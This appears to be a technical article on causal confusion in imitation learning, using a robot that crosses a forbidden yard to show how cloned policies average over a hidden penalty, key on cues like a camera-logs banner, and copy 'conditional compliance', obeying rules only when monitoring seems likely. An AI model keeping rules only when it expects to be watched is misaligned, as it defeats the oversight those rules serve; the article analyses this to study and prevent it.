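# Causal confusion when imitating agents whose choices were shaped by unseen incentives

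## Copying behaviour without seeing its reasons: the problem and its terms

Causal confusion is a failure of imitation learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from records of another agent's behaviour. The system learns to rely on something that accompanied the recorded behaviour but did not cause it, and it fails when the two no longer occur together. The risk is greater when the record omits the real cause, such as a penalty the agent was avoiding.

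In an invented example, a delivery robot carries parcels between two buildings, and the shortest route crosses a yard that the site rules close to robots. Crossing saves time worth 3 points on the robot's score. In some shifts, the operator runs a camera and deducts 10 points for each crossing, and the robot is told this when the shift begins. Over 100 shifts of ten trips each, the penalty applies in 80 shifts, and the robot goes around the yard on all 800 of those trips. In the other 20 shifts, it crosses the yard on every trip. An engineer then trains a second robot on records of the 1,000 trips, which include the time, the parcel, the robot's position and the route it took, but not whether the penalty applied.

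### The vocabulary of imitation

A policy is a rule that turns what an agent observes into an action, or into probabilities over actions. In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) let the rule depend on the agent's whole history of perceptions and decisions. The first robot is the demonstrator and the second is the imitator. The fine is a hidden incentive, meaning a penalty or reward that influenced the demonstrator's choices but is missing from the imitator's data. A governed trace is a record of what an agent did while subject to rules, monitoring and sanctions, such as the demonstrator's trip log.

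Behavioural cloning, the simplest way to copy a demonstrator, treats imitation as supervised learning. It trains the imitator's policy π to predict the demonstrator's action from what the imitator observes, by maximising the sum of log π(action | observation) over all recorded pairs. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward under which the demonstrator's behaviour makes sense, then trains a policy to earn that reward.

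Cloning has a weakness even when the record is complete. The imitator trains on situations that the demonstrator's actions led to, but has to act in situations that its own actions lead to. This is called distribution shift, or often "covariate shift". An early mistake can take the imitator into situations the demonstrator never encountered, where its predictions are unreliable. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that a policy that errs with probability ε in the demonstrator's situations can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps of its own. At one error per thousand and 100 steps, that is ten mistakes, compared with the 0.1 that the error rate on the demonstrator's data would suggest.

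Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects on-policy data, meaning data from the situations that the imitator's own actions lead to. The demonstrator first supplies some runs, and the engineer trains an imitator on them. The imitator then acts, and the demonstrator labels each situation it reaches with the action the imitator should have taken. The engineer adds these labels to the old data, retrains and repeats. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the method as behavioural cloning with an interactive loop for collecting data. Mistakes then grow in proportion to T, as long as the demonstrator could recover quickly from the imitator's slips. The method requires the demonstrator to stay available to label new situations.

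The other terms come from the study of causes. A confounder is an unrecorded variable that influences two or more recorded ones and so creates a misleading correlation between them. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) illustrates why this matters for action with an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The season affects both how long a farmer's sprinkler runs and how much it rains, and both of these make the pavement slippery. If the sprinkler runs mostly in dry months, finding it on is evidence of dry weather, which changes how slippery we should expect the pavement to be. Switching it on by hand provides no evidence about the weather. The first case is an observation, written P(slippery | sprinkler on), and the second is an intervention, written P(slippery | do(sprinkler on)). The two probabilities can differ even though the sprinkler wets the pavement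 in the same way in both cases.

Bareinboim and colleagues add a further level and sort questions into seeing, doing and imagining. In the yard example, a seeing question is how often the first robot went round. A doing question is what it would do if the operator abolished the fine. An imagining question is whether it would have crossed last Tuesday, when it went round, if there had been no fine that day. Only the seeing question can be answered directly from the trip log, and most of what engineers want to know falls under the other two kinds.

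### A false cue, a repeated action and a missing cause

The standard example of causal confusion comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). Two identical neural networks learn to drive from the same human's recordings. One receives an image of the windshield and dashboard, and the other receives the same image with the dashboard masked. Both predict the driver's actions well on the recordings. On the road, the network with the masked dashboard drives well and the other does not, even though it has more information. The dashboard has an indicator light that comes on when the driver brakes, so in the recordings the light predicts braking almost perfectly. The network with the full view has learned to brake only when the light is on, but the light stays off until the car brakes. Switching the light on or off by hand would have exposed the error,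 because the human driver's braking would not have changed.

De Haan and colleagues, who also induced the failure in simulated control tasks, attribute it to a confounder, the previous situation and action, which influence both the brake light and the next action. In *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021), Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues object that this confounder is recorded. They argue that when every variable is recorded, cloning finds the right policy given unlimited data that cover all situations, so the trouble comes from limited data or a limited model, and distribution shift then magnifies it. They grant that an unrecorded confounder would spoil the imitator even with infinite data. The objection is largely about the word "causal", and the driving network fails under either description. But the objection does separate two problems that need different solutions. On-policy data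 can correct reliance on the brake light, because DAgger would gather many scenes labelled "brake" in which a pedestrian is ahead and the light is off. Such labels can't supply a variable that was never recorded, however many are collected.

An imitator's own last action can mislead it in much the same way as the brake light. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, describe a car that waits at a red light and drives off when it turns green. A policy that just repeats the previous action predicts every action in this recording correctly except the change from brake to throttle, but if it controls the car, it never sets off. They call this the copycat problem and expect it wherever the demonstrator's actions are strongly correlated over time and the imitator can recover past actions from its inputs. Two successive camera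 frames may be enough to recover them, even without an explicit log.

Wen and colleagues regard the copycat problem as the most common form of causal confusion, and the brake light does little more than show the driver's last action. Understandably, *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) lists "copycat", "inertia" and "causal confusion" as three labels for the same symptom. The copycat problem is still worth distinguishing from causal confusion in general, because a false cue can be unrelated to the imitator's past actions, and a fix aimed at those actions will not address it.

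The imitation gap arises instead from privileged information, meaning information that the demonstrator has and the imitator lacks. The gap is the part of the demonstrator's behaviour that no policy limited to the imitator's observations can reproduce. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a set of doors. When there are four, the first needs a long code and gives a reward of 1. Of the other three, one gives a reward of 2 and the others give −2 each, and the good door changes from episode to episode. A demonstrator who knows the good door opens it every time. An imitator without that knowledge sees the three uncoded doors opened equally often, chooses among them equally often, and loses two thirds of a point per episode on average. It would do better to work out the code and take the certain reward of 1, but the demonstrator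 never had a reason to show this. No false cue misled the imitator, which learned everything the demonstrations contain.

(Usage varies. Weihs and colleagues apply "imitation gap" to the difference between the two policies, *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) applies it to the mismatch in what the two sides observe, and *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) to the resulting loss in expected return.)

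### How one hidden fine can cause all of these failures

The yard example produces an imitation gap. If the record doesn't show whether the fine applied, the second robot cannot distinguish trips made in the 80 shifts with the fine from trips made in the 20 without it, and the best it can do as a predictor is to go round with probability 0.8. Asking the first robot for DAgger labels changes little, because its labels also depend on the fine, so it will label the same spot "go round" in one shift and "cross" in another.

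The gap can also lead an imitator to rely on false cues. Suppose that the operator hangs up a banner saying that camera logs are kept, in 75 of the 80 fined shifts and in none of the others, and that the recorded images show it. The banner is an enforcement cue, a visible feature that tends to accompany the hidden incentive without being it. The first robot acted on its shift notice and ignored the banner. But the operator's decision to enforce affects both the banner and the route, and since that decision is unrecorded, it is a confounder in the full sense, the kind that Spencer and colleagues could not find in the brake-light setting. With the banner as an input, the imitator can predict 950 of the 1,000 trips instead of 800. It learns to go round whenever the banner is up and to cross four times in five when it is not. At a site that fines every crossing but has no banner, it will break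 the rule on most trips. Its behaviour there is a case of conditional compliance, keeping a rule only where a violation seems likely to be noticed, but based on the wrong cue.

Past actions predict the route even better. The fine lasts for a whole shift, so the first robot's previous route shows whether the fine applies. An imitator that can see that route learns to go round with probability 0.8 on the first trip of a shift and to repeat the previous route on every later trip. The route it gives the higher probability is correct for 980 of the recorded trips and wrong only for the first trip of each shift without a fine. When the imitator runs on its own, it picks its first route with the same probabilities, so it has a one-in-five chance of crossing. If it crosses, it does so nine more times, because its history now matches that of a shift without a fine.

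Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, isolate the error in this last step. A prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, with a frog in the other, and an expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's choices, but not the prize's location, has to pick a box at random. If it then treats its own pick as it would treat the expert's, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being in that box, when the correct probability is still one half. This is an error because the model's own action is an intervention and, unlike the expert's action, gives no evidence about the hidden variable. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, show that the resulting behaviour can persist despite feedback. Their learner chooses among five levers, one of them correct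 in each episode, and receives noisy feedback after every pull. In the settings where cloning fails, the learner picks a lever at random and keeps pulling it, so it is right in only one episode out of five even after 2,000 steps of feedback. Learners that train on-policy find the correct lever wherever the feedback carries any information about it. A missing cause can therefore produce the copycat problem, although the problem can also arise when every cause is recorded.

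Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, describe a case that combines a missing cause with a false cue and involves no incentive. A simulated ant-like robot walks through a maze. The missing cause is the direction its body points, which the demonstrator can sense and the imitator cannot. The imitator has a compass that seems to supply this information, but the compass is a false cue because it also responds to an unrecorded wind. An imitator trained on both position and compass might learn to turn right when the compass points east, and it walks into walls when the wind changes.

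### Four policies an engineer might want

Calling any of these outcomes a failure presupposes a target, and the robot's log is compatible with at least four.

- The averaged policy is the demonstrator's behaviour averaged over hidden incentives, given what the imitator sees. With no cue available, it crosses on one trip in five. A planner who wants to simulate how often the existing fleet crosses the yard should want this one (though it will scatter the crossings over all shifts, when the real ones came in blocks of ten).
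- The always-penalised policy acts everywhere as the demonstrator acted when the penalty applied, so it never crosses. It is the right target if the rule exists because people walk in the yard, and they walk there whether or not the camera is running.
- The unpenalised policy acts everywhere as the demonstrator acted when no penalty applied, and crosses on every trip. It suits a new site with the same layout, an empty yard and no rule, where a robot that went round would waste 3 points a trip in deference to someone else's regulations.
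- The responsive policy adjusts to the actual penalty as the demonstrator did. It makes sense where the penalty is a price that follows a real and changing cost, say 10 points while a school group is in the yard and nothing otherwise, and where the imitator can see the price. A proposal in *Institutional AI* (2026) to clone agents governed by sanctions, with the institutional context among the inputs, points towards this target.

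Whether it is right to cross the yard only when there is no fine depends on when people are there. If the fine applies only when the school group is in the yard, this behaviour is sensible. If people are always in the yard, the demonstrator is holding back only when it would be fined, which is conditional compliance, and a faithful copy reproduces that fault.

The data do not determine which of the four policies an imitator should learn. Behavioural cloning tends towards the averaged policy because its training objective favours whichever policy best predicts the log, regardless of which policy anyone needs. The log does not determine what the other three policies are, either. Suppose that the fine had applied in all 100 shifts, and that the first robot had crossed and incurred it in 20 of them because its parcels were late and crossing was worth more than 10 points. If the log omitted both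 lateness and the fine, it would contain the same 1,000 rows. Yet acting as the demonstrator acted under penalty would now mean crossing on a fifth of all trips instead of never crossing, and there would be no unpenalised behaviour to copy.

A column for the fine would settle that ambiguity. The engineer could then train on the fined trips, on the unfined trips, or on all trips with the fine as an input. She would still have to choose among these, and the choice depends on the purpose of the rule about the yard, which a log of routes does not record.

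## What a copied policy converges to when a penalty is hidden

Given unlimited data and a flexible enough model, behavioural cloning converges to the demonstrators' behaviour averaged over the hidden penalty. A short calculation shows why, and how this average changes with the loss, the inputs and the data.

In a less tidy version of the yard example, a robot either takes the forbidden shortcut or goes round at each step of an episode. The operator monitors a random 80% of whole episodes and fines shortcuts only in those. The demonstrators know whether an episode is monitored, and they take the shortcut at 5% of steps if it is and 90% if it is not. Given whether the episode is monitored, each step is independent of the others. The log records every step but not whether the episode was monitored, and the clone (the imitator trained on this log) is never told either.

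### Why cloning averages

Write *a* for the action, *o* for what the imitator observes and *u* for the hidden incentive, here "monitored" or "unmonitored". Behavioural cloning looks for the policy π with the lowest expected log loss, the average of −log π(a | o) over the recorded pairs. At any given observation, that loss is the sum of two parts:

expected loss at o = H(P(a | o)) + KL(P(a | o) ‖ π(a | o))

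H is the entropy of the recorded actions, a measure of how unpredictable they are for someone who knows only *o*. Training cannot change it. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are equal, so the loss is lowest when π(a | o) = P(a | o). By the ordinary rules of probability, that target is an average over the hidden incentive:

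π(a | o) = P(a | o) = Σ_u P(u | o) P(a | o, u)

The cloned policy averages the demonstrators' behavior across regimes, weighting each regime by its probability given the observation. With 80% of episodes monitored, and demonstrators taking the forbidden shortcut in 5% of monitored episodes and 90% of unmonitored ones, a clone that observes no cue to the monitoring takes the shortcut with probability 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.22 in both regimes. This is more than four times the demonstrators' rate in monitored episodes and about a quarter of their rate in unmonitored ones.

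Weihs and colleagues prove this result under the name "policy averaging". In their version, the weights come from the distribution of situations the engineer trained on, so the monitoring rate at the site where the clone will work does not affect them. Because the loss adds up over steps, the weights depend on the number of steps recorded in each situation rather than the number of episodes. If monitored episodes lasted twice as long, say because going round takes time, eight ninths of the recorded steps would come from them and the clone's rate would fall to 14.4%, even though every demonstrator had behaved exactly as before.

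*PAST* (Feng, Feng and Chen, 2026) and *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) calculate the part of the loss that no student can remove when a language model learns from a better-informed teacher. It equals the conditional mutual information I(a; u | o), which is how much information *u* adds about the action once *o* is known. In the yard this is 0.44 bits per step. The clone's loss levels off at 0.76 bits, and the other 0.32 come from the demonstrators' own randomness. The engineer sees only the total, which is equally consistent with demonstrators who had no hidden reasons and took the shortcut at random 22% of the time.

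### Other losses and decoding rules

Minimizing squared error also produces an average, but of the actions themselves. For a yes-or-no choice coded as 1 and 0, the best prediction is again 0.22, and an imitator that treats this number as a probability behaves as before. For a continuous action, the average can make no sense as an action. If the shortcut means steering at 0° and the detour at 30°, the best prediction is 0.78 × 30° = 23.4°, a heading that no demonstrator chose and that may lead to the fence between the two routes.

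Log loss minimises the divergence in the direction KL(demonstrator ‖ imitator), known as forward KL. Reverse KL swaps the two, and engineers use it mainly in distillation, where a teacher model can score the actions that the student produces. Di, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation*, work out the best policy for a student that has to stay close to several teachers at once. If we let each regime play the part of a teacher, their result is a normalised geometric mean:

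π(a) ∝ P(a | monitored)^0.8 × P(a | unmonitored)^0.2

This gives a shortcut rate of 12.8%, against 22% for the ordinary average. *Learning from Own Solutions* (2026) explains the difference by noting that a geometric mean is large only where every teacher assigns a non-negligible probability. If the monitored demonstrators had never taken the shortcut, the student's rate would be zero however often the others took it. The same effect can suppress good actions. Di and colleagues show that a teacher with a small weight can nearly eliminate the correct answer by giving it a low enough probability.

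The 12.8% figure depends on comparing the student with one regime at a time, which requires a scorer who knows the regime. Reverse KL measured against the pooled log would give 22% again, because forward and reverse KL are both zero when the policy equals the pooled distribution.

How the engineer picks actions from the finished policy matters at least as much as the loss. Sampling at a low temperature raises each probability to a power above one and rescales, which makes the more probable actions even more likely. At temperature 0.5 the probabilities are squared, and the shortcut rate drops from 22% to 7.4%. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable action, so the clone never uses the shortcut. *Transcendence* (2024) describes low-temperature sampling as a majority vote among the demonstrators, and notes that the vote can outperform every one of them if most lean towards the right action.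 Here most steps come from monitored episodes, so the majority favours following the rule. If the operator had monitored fewer than 47% of episodes, greedy decoding would take the shortcut at every step. So when a greedily decoded clone never breaks the rule, the reason may be how common monitoring was in the data.

### A banner shifts the weights

Now suppose the recorded images include the banner about camera logs. It hangs in 95% of monitored episodes and 10% of unmonitored ones, and the demonstrators again ignore it. The averaging formula still holds, but the banner is now part of *o*, so it changes the weights.

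- With the banner up, the probability that the episode is monitored is 0.76 / (0.76 + 0.02) = 97.4%, and the clone takes the shortcut at 7.2% of steps.
- With no banner, that probability is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.18) = 18.2%, and the clone takes the shortcut at 74.5% of steps.

As long as the operator keeps hanging banners as before, this clone copies the demonstrators fairly well. It breaks the rule at 10.5% of steps in monitored episodes and 67.8% in unmonitored ones. It also predicts their actions much better than a clone that ignores the banner, because the banner cuts the irreducible loss from 0.44 bits to 0.15. Ordinary training will therefore strongly favour it, and so will a test on held-out episodes from the same site.

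If someone takes the banner down for cleaning during a monitored episode, the demonstrators would stay at 5%, but the clone would rise to 74.5%. Removing the banner is an intervention that doesn't change the monitoring, but the clone responds as it would if it had observed an episode without a banner. More data of the same kind would only make its estimate of 74.5% more precise, because that is the correct conditional probability for the log.

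### When every demonstration carried the penalty

The weights can also favour compliance with the rule. If the operator had monitored every recorded episode, P(monitored | o) would be 1 for every observation in the log, the average would have only one term, and the clone would take the shortcut at 5% of steps. Unlike the demonstrators, it would keep to 5% when the operator stopped monitoring, because it would not have learned that monitoring makes a difference. The engineer would get this always-penalised policy by leaving the penalty out of the inputs.

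The banner also loses its influence on the clone. If it hung in 95% of these episodes, the log still contains plenty of steps without it, and the demonstrators took the shortcut at 5% of those as well, so the clone has no statistical reason to treat the two cases differently. The clone copies this 5% rate whether the fine deterred the demonstrators or they simply disliked the shortcut. Both explanations predict the same log, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to infer the demonstrators' motives.

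All this holds only for situations that the data cover. Di and colleagues note in their proofs that contexts with zero probability in the training data do not affect the objective, so a policy can do anything in them without changing its loss. For example, if the operator monitored every recorded episode, the log may well contain no notice saying that the cameras are off for repairs. The 5% is then no guide to what the clone does when it encounters such a notice. Its behaviour will depend on how the network generalises and on whatever else it has learned, which for a language model may include a good deal of text about what people do when nobody is watching.

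The same gap appears if the engineer records the monitoring and adds it as an input. The input is "on" in every row, so training doesn't determine what the clone should do when it is "off". She would need to add unmonitored demonstrations, and the clone would then learn the 90%.

The demonstrations also fail to cover some long histories. At a rate of 5%, ten shortcuts in a row occur about once in ten trillion sequences, so a clone that conditions on its past and reaches such a sequence has no examples of what to do next.

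### The clone's own actions as false evidence

Suppose the log is again mixed, with 80% of episodes monitored, but the banner is removed and the clone can see the steps already taken in the current episode. When the clone predicts the demonstrators' actions, those steps are excellent evidence of whether the episode is monitored. A single shortcut multiplies the odds that it is unmonitored by 0.90 / 0.05 = 18, and a single detour divides them by 9.5. Using this evidence lowers the clone's log loss, and by the averaging formula it learns the following rates.

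| Steps so far | Probability of "unmonitored" | Shortcut rate at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 22.0% |
| One shortcut | 81.8% | 74.5% |
| One detour | 2.6% | 7.2% |
| One of each | 32.1% | 32.3% |
| Two shortcuts | 98.8% | 89.0% |
| Two detours | 0.3% | 5.2% |

(The rates after one step equal those for the banner because going round, like the banner, occurs in 95% of monitored cases and 10% of unmonitored ones.)

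When the clone acts, the earlier steps in its input are its own rather than the demonstrators'. At the first step, it takes the shortcut at random with probability 22%. If it does, that violation raises the probability to 74.5% at the next step, and a second violation raises it to 89%, although nothing has made monitoring less likely.

Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion and locate the mistake in one term of Bayes' rule. As in their example of the two boxes, only the demonstrator's action is evidence about *u*, and the clone's own action should leave the probabilities where they were:

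watching a demonstrator: P(u | a) ∝ P(u) P(a | u)

acting oneself: P(u | do(a)) = P(u)

An offline clone applies the upper formula in both cases. The factor P(a | u), which should drop out, is the factor of 18.

Multiplying the clone's probabilities for each step gives the probability of the entire sequence in the log, so the clone's episodes have the same distribution as the recorded ones. About four in five look like monitored episodes, with shortcuts at 5% of steps, and about one in five looks like an unmonitored episode, with shortcuts at 90%. Monitoring determined the type of each episode in the log, but the clone's type depends on its first few random choices, whether or not it is actually monitored. About a fifth of the episodes that the operator monitors will therefore have shortcuts at 90% of steps.

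Little is lost as long as the clone receives no information about the regime. Its overall shortcut rate is still 22%, the same as if it ignored its history, and only the grouping has changed, with over four fifths of its shortcuts now falling in a fifth of its episodes. When the clone does receive information about the regime, self-delusion stops it from using that information, as a small simulation by Ortega and colleagues shows. An expert facing five levers pulls the best one 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The best lever pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The researchers built the exact probabilistic model of this expert and had the model play 20 rounds without knowing which lever was best. Of three runs that treated past pulls as evidence, two settled on a bad lever, and one of these pulled it in 19 of the 20 rounds for five payouts.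 All three runs that treated past pulls as interventions tried several levers and were mostly pulling the best one by the end.

Language models show a related effect. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a table of words and numbers and asked them to keep a running sum as new words arrived. They then rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose, even in models of over 200 billion parameters that were almost perfect when the history was clean. Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which reason before each answer, were unaffected even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have weakened the tendency to continue the context, or that the models may benefit from no longer having their earlier reasoning in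 view. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that the task also matters, since a written counter that only goes up by one stayed accurate where the running sum failed. These experiments involve no hidden incentives, so they bear only on the general tendency to continue in the manner of one's own past output. They suggest that this tendency depends on how a model is trained and used.

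### What on-policy training can recover

Now suppose the robots have a weak clue, a lamp that is lit at 60% of monitored steps and 40% of unmonitored ones. Each lit lamp divides the odds of "unmonitored" by 1.5, and each dark one multiplies them by 1.5. If the offline clone starts a monitored episode with a few shortcuts, it takes about nine more and one detour over the next ten steps. Each shortcut multiplies the odds by 18, and the detour divides them by 9.5. The lamps, six lit and four dark, divide them by only 2.25 in total. The clone will almost certainly never recover, even though the lamps together keep favoring "monitored".

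An imitator that used only the lamps to infer whether it was monitored, ignoring its own steps, would do much better. After 100 monitored steps, with 60 lamps lit and 40 dark, the odds in favour of monitoring would have grown from 4:1 to about 13,000:1. The imitator would then take the shortcut at 5% of steps, like the demonstrators.

On-policy training produces this second imitator without anyone programming the correction. In the version Ortega and colleagues call counterfactual teaching, the imitator predicts what the expert would do and then takes its own action. The expert, who knows *u*, reveals the action it would have taken, and the loss depends on the probability the imitator gave to that action. The averaging formula still applies, but the histories now consist of the imitator's own steps, which are equally likely in both regimes and so carry no information about *u*. Only the lamps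 help to predict the labels, so minimizing log loss trains the imitator to rely on them. Di and colleagues derive the same cancellation for distillation. Because the student wrote the text so far, the text's probability is the same whichever teacher is scoring it, and it drops out of the weights.

In practice this resembles DAgger, but Ortega and colleagues stress that the purpose is different. DAgger corrects errors in unfamiliar situations, and its advantage shrinks as the imitator's predictions of the expert become exact. With a hidden variable, neither a more expressive model nor more data removes the bias, and training requires the expert's answers on the imitator's own histories.

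Swamy and colleagues work out when this is enough to match the expert in the long run. They assume that the hidden context stays fixed for the whole episode, that the history eventually reveals it, and that early mistakes are recoverable. Under these conditions, an on-policy learner's average shortfall per step in a long episode is at most ε × H, where ε is the error that remains late in the episode, measured on the learner's own histories, and H is the most reward the expert can lose in recovering from one mistake. If ε goes to zero, so does the shortfall. For offline learners, the bound contains the sum of all errors made during the episode, including the early ones, which are unavoidable because the learner cannot know the context yet. They prove that this bound is tight for some problems, in which an offline learner can predict the expert's late actions perfectly on the expert's histories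 and still never match the expert when it acts.

Offline training does not always fail. In the five-lever task of Swamy and colleagues, a slight change in how noisy the feedback is, or in how often the expert errs, can take the offline learner from matching the expert to hardly beating chance. The learner tolerates noisier feedback when the expert makes more mistakes, which they explain by the greater overlap between the expert's and learner's actions. The lamp arithmetic also suggests that a sloppier expert's actions reveal less about the context, so the learner's own actions mislead it less and the feedback may outweigh them. If the demonstrators in the yard had taken the shortcut at 40% of steps when monitored and 50% when not, a shortcut would multiply the odds of being unmonitored by only 1.25, less than the effect of a single lamp.

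Swamy and colleagues also tested the idea on simulated robots. In one task, a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah has to run at a target speed. The expert knows the target, but the learner sees only whether it is running above or below it. Giving a behavioural clone the last five time steps made its performance worse. The same history did not make DAgger worse and, given enough time in the episode, improved its predictions of the expert. In a second task, a four-legged robot learned its target speed only at step 200. Every method's error then dropped, most of all for the on-policy learners. These results are averages over four runs on two tasks, but other driving and control experiments have also found that clones given a history tend to repeat their previous actions.

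In the yard, without the lamp or some other trace of the monitoring, an on-policy imitator cannot infer the regime from the history and stays at 22% permanently (or at 12.8% with the reverse KL objective). If a single shortcut can injure someone, later success does not make up for the imitator's early mistakes. Where all the conditions for on-policy imitation hold, the training corrects the self-delusion and the imitator copies the demonstrators' conditional compliance in full. It infers from the lamps whether anyone is monitoring, goes round if so, and otherwise takes the shortcut at 90% of steps.

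An engineer with only the log cannot reproduce this procedure by replaying recorded episodes, for reasons Ortega and colleagues explain. Suppose the recorded demonstrator took the detour at the first step and the imitator, in training, takes the shortcut. The rest of that recording is now useless, because it shows what happened after a detour. Switching to a recording that begins with a shortcut does not help, since it probably comes from an unmonitored episode, and its later steps would reintroduce the correlation the engineer wants to remove. A log containing every possible sequence would have the same problem.

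The engineer can add an assumption about the hidden cause. In the yard log, episodes fall into two groups, with shortcut rates near 5% and near 90%. If she assumes that a single two-valued cause, fixed within each episode, produced both groups, she can estimate the two policies and the behaviour of the lamp under each, and then do the corrected calculation. Ortega and colleagues regard the general problem of building such assumptions into training as open. Where some online training is possible, *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) recommends doing it last. The model first learns the structure of the task offline, which takes most of the data, and a shorter online phase then removes the delusion.

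### A perfect teacher whose success does not transfer

On-policy training also has a limit, and Feng and colleagues give an extreme example. They study on-policy self-distillation, in which a copy of a language model receives extra information and then teaches the original model on text the original wrote. In their method, the extra information includes the original model's complete response, so the teacher's feedback on each word can depend on the words that come after it.

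In the example, a response is a string of T bits, and a checker accepts it only if all the bits are equal. The student picks every bit at random, so it passes with probability 2^(1−T), or about 0.2% for ten bits. The teacher is given the last bit of the student's response and recommends that bit at every position. A string written by this rule has all its bits equal, so it always passes. But at each position the student has access only to the earlier bits, which carry no information about the last one. The teacher recommends 0 half of the time and 1 the other half, so the averaged target is one half at every position. The student already picks bits with that probability, so even perfect training on the teacher's advice doesn't change it.

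The teacher and the student disagree by a full bit at every position, and the student can learn none of that disagreement. A large gap between the two therefore doesn't show that the student has much to gain, and neither does a high success rate for the teacher. Feng and colleagues prove that the student gains only if the teacher's recommendations, averaged over everything the student cannot observe, favour actions that raise the chance of success when the student itself continues from there. Experiments with language models have begun to measure how often real teachers meet this condition.

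The example also shows that the offline clone's habit of repeating itself is not always a fault. A student trained on strings that the teacher wrote learns to pick the first bit at random and then repeat it. This passes every time, because either bit is correct as long as the student sticks to it. In the yard, however, the operator has decided about the monitoring before the robot takes its first step, and repeating that step does not change the decision.

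## When causal structure lets the imitator make up for what it cannot see

An imitator that averages over a hidden penalty can't match the demonstrator's behaviour in each regime, but it may still produce the same results overall. That depends on whether the penalty, or whatever triggers it, affects the results other than through the demonstrator's action. A causal diagram can express this condition precisely.

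### How to read a causal diagram

A causal diagram has a node for every variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. In Pearl's sprinkler example, the season has arrows to the sprinkler and the rain, and both have arrows to the slippery pavement. Any path between two variables can carry a correlation, whichever way its arrows point, but knowing the value of a variable on the path can open or close the path.

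The path sprinkler ← season → rain is open at first, because a running sprinkler suggests a dry month. It closes once we know the season, since the sprinkler is then no further evidence about the rain. Knowing the middle variable also closes a chain such as season → rain → pavement. The path sprinkler → pavement ← rain is instead closed until we check the pavement. Checking opens it, because if the pavement is slippery and the sprinkler is off, it has probably rained. The pavement is a collider on this path, a variable where two arrows meet, and using a collider as an input creates a correlation between its causes.

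### What the imitability criterion decides

*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) uses causal diagrams to work out when imitation can succeed. Its criterion takes a diagram that includes the unrecorded variables and a list of the variables the imitator may use when it acts. The diagram must contain the outcome to be reproduced, even if the log does not. The outcome is imitable if, in every world that fits the diagram, the engineer can compute from the log a policy that gives the outcome the same probability distribution as the demonstrator's behaviour did.

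An analyst applies the π-backdoor criterion by deleting the arrows that leave the action, then looking for a set Z of variables the policy may use that closes every remaining path between the action and the outcome. Zhang and colleagues call such a set, which may be empty, π-backdoor admissible. Behavioural cloning with Z as its only inputs then reproduces the outcome. If no such set exists, no policy can reproduce the outcome in every world that fits the diagram.

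Their example is a drone that films motorway traffic. The recordings show the speeds and positions of the cars but not the tail light of the car in front, which the human driver can see. The tail light affects both the driver's acceleration and how good that acceleration is, so the path acceleration ← tail light → performance stays open however the imitator uses the speeds and positions. In their numerical version, one of two accelerations is right for each combination of traffic and light, and the driver always picks it and scores 1. Given the drone data, the light is equally likely to be on or off, so a clone that perfectly learns the recorded probabilities picks each acceleration half the time and scores 0.5. If the light influenced the driver but had no effect of its own on performance, the path would disappear and cloning would succeed.

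An admissible set is sufficient because of the following identity, in which *a* is the action and *y* the outcome:

P(y) = Σ P(z) P(a | z) P(y | do(a), z), summed over a and z

The last factor would normally be P(y | a, z), which describes what happens when we watch the demonstrator take action *a*. Because every other path is closed, it also describes what happens when we intervene to set the action to *a*. The imitator's outcomes follow the same formula with its policy π(a | z) in place of P(a | z), so if π(a | z) = P(a | z), its outcomes have the same distribution as the demonstrator's.

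Zhang and colleagues also show that the set is necessary. Whenever no admissible set exists, they can construct an environment in which every imitator fails. They place hidden coin flips along the open path and make the outcome depend on whether a sum is odd or even. When the demonstrator acts, each coin enters the sum twice, so the coins cancel out and the outcome is always the same. The imitator's action no longer includes the hidden coins that the demonstrator's did, so one coin is left over and the outcome is 50/50 under any policy. Real environments rarely look like this, so a clone may still do well when a problem is "not imitable", but there is no guarantee that it will.

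### The hidden penalty in two diagrams

The robots in the previous section use the forbidden shortcut at 5% of steps in the 80% of episodes that the operator monitors, and at 90% of steps in the rest. Their clone uses it at 22% of steps. The outcome here is a near miss, which happens whenever a robot takes the shortcut while people are in the yard.

In the first case, the operator monitors at random, and people are in the yard at 10% of steps whether or not anyone is monitoring. The diagram is monitoring → route → near miss ← people. Deleting the arrow out of "route" leaves no path between the route and the near miss, so the empty set is admissible. The demonstrators cause near misses at 22% × 10% = 2.2% of steps, and so does the clone. The clone takes the shortcut in the wrong episodes, but those episodes are no more dangerous than the others.

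In the second case, the operator monitors exactly the episodes when people are in the yard. This opens the path route ← monitoring ← people → near miss. The demonstrators cause near misses on 4% of steps (80% × 5%), and the clone on 17.6% (80% × 22%).

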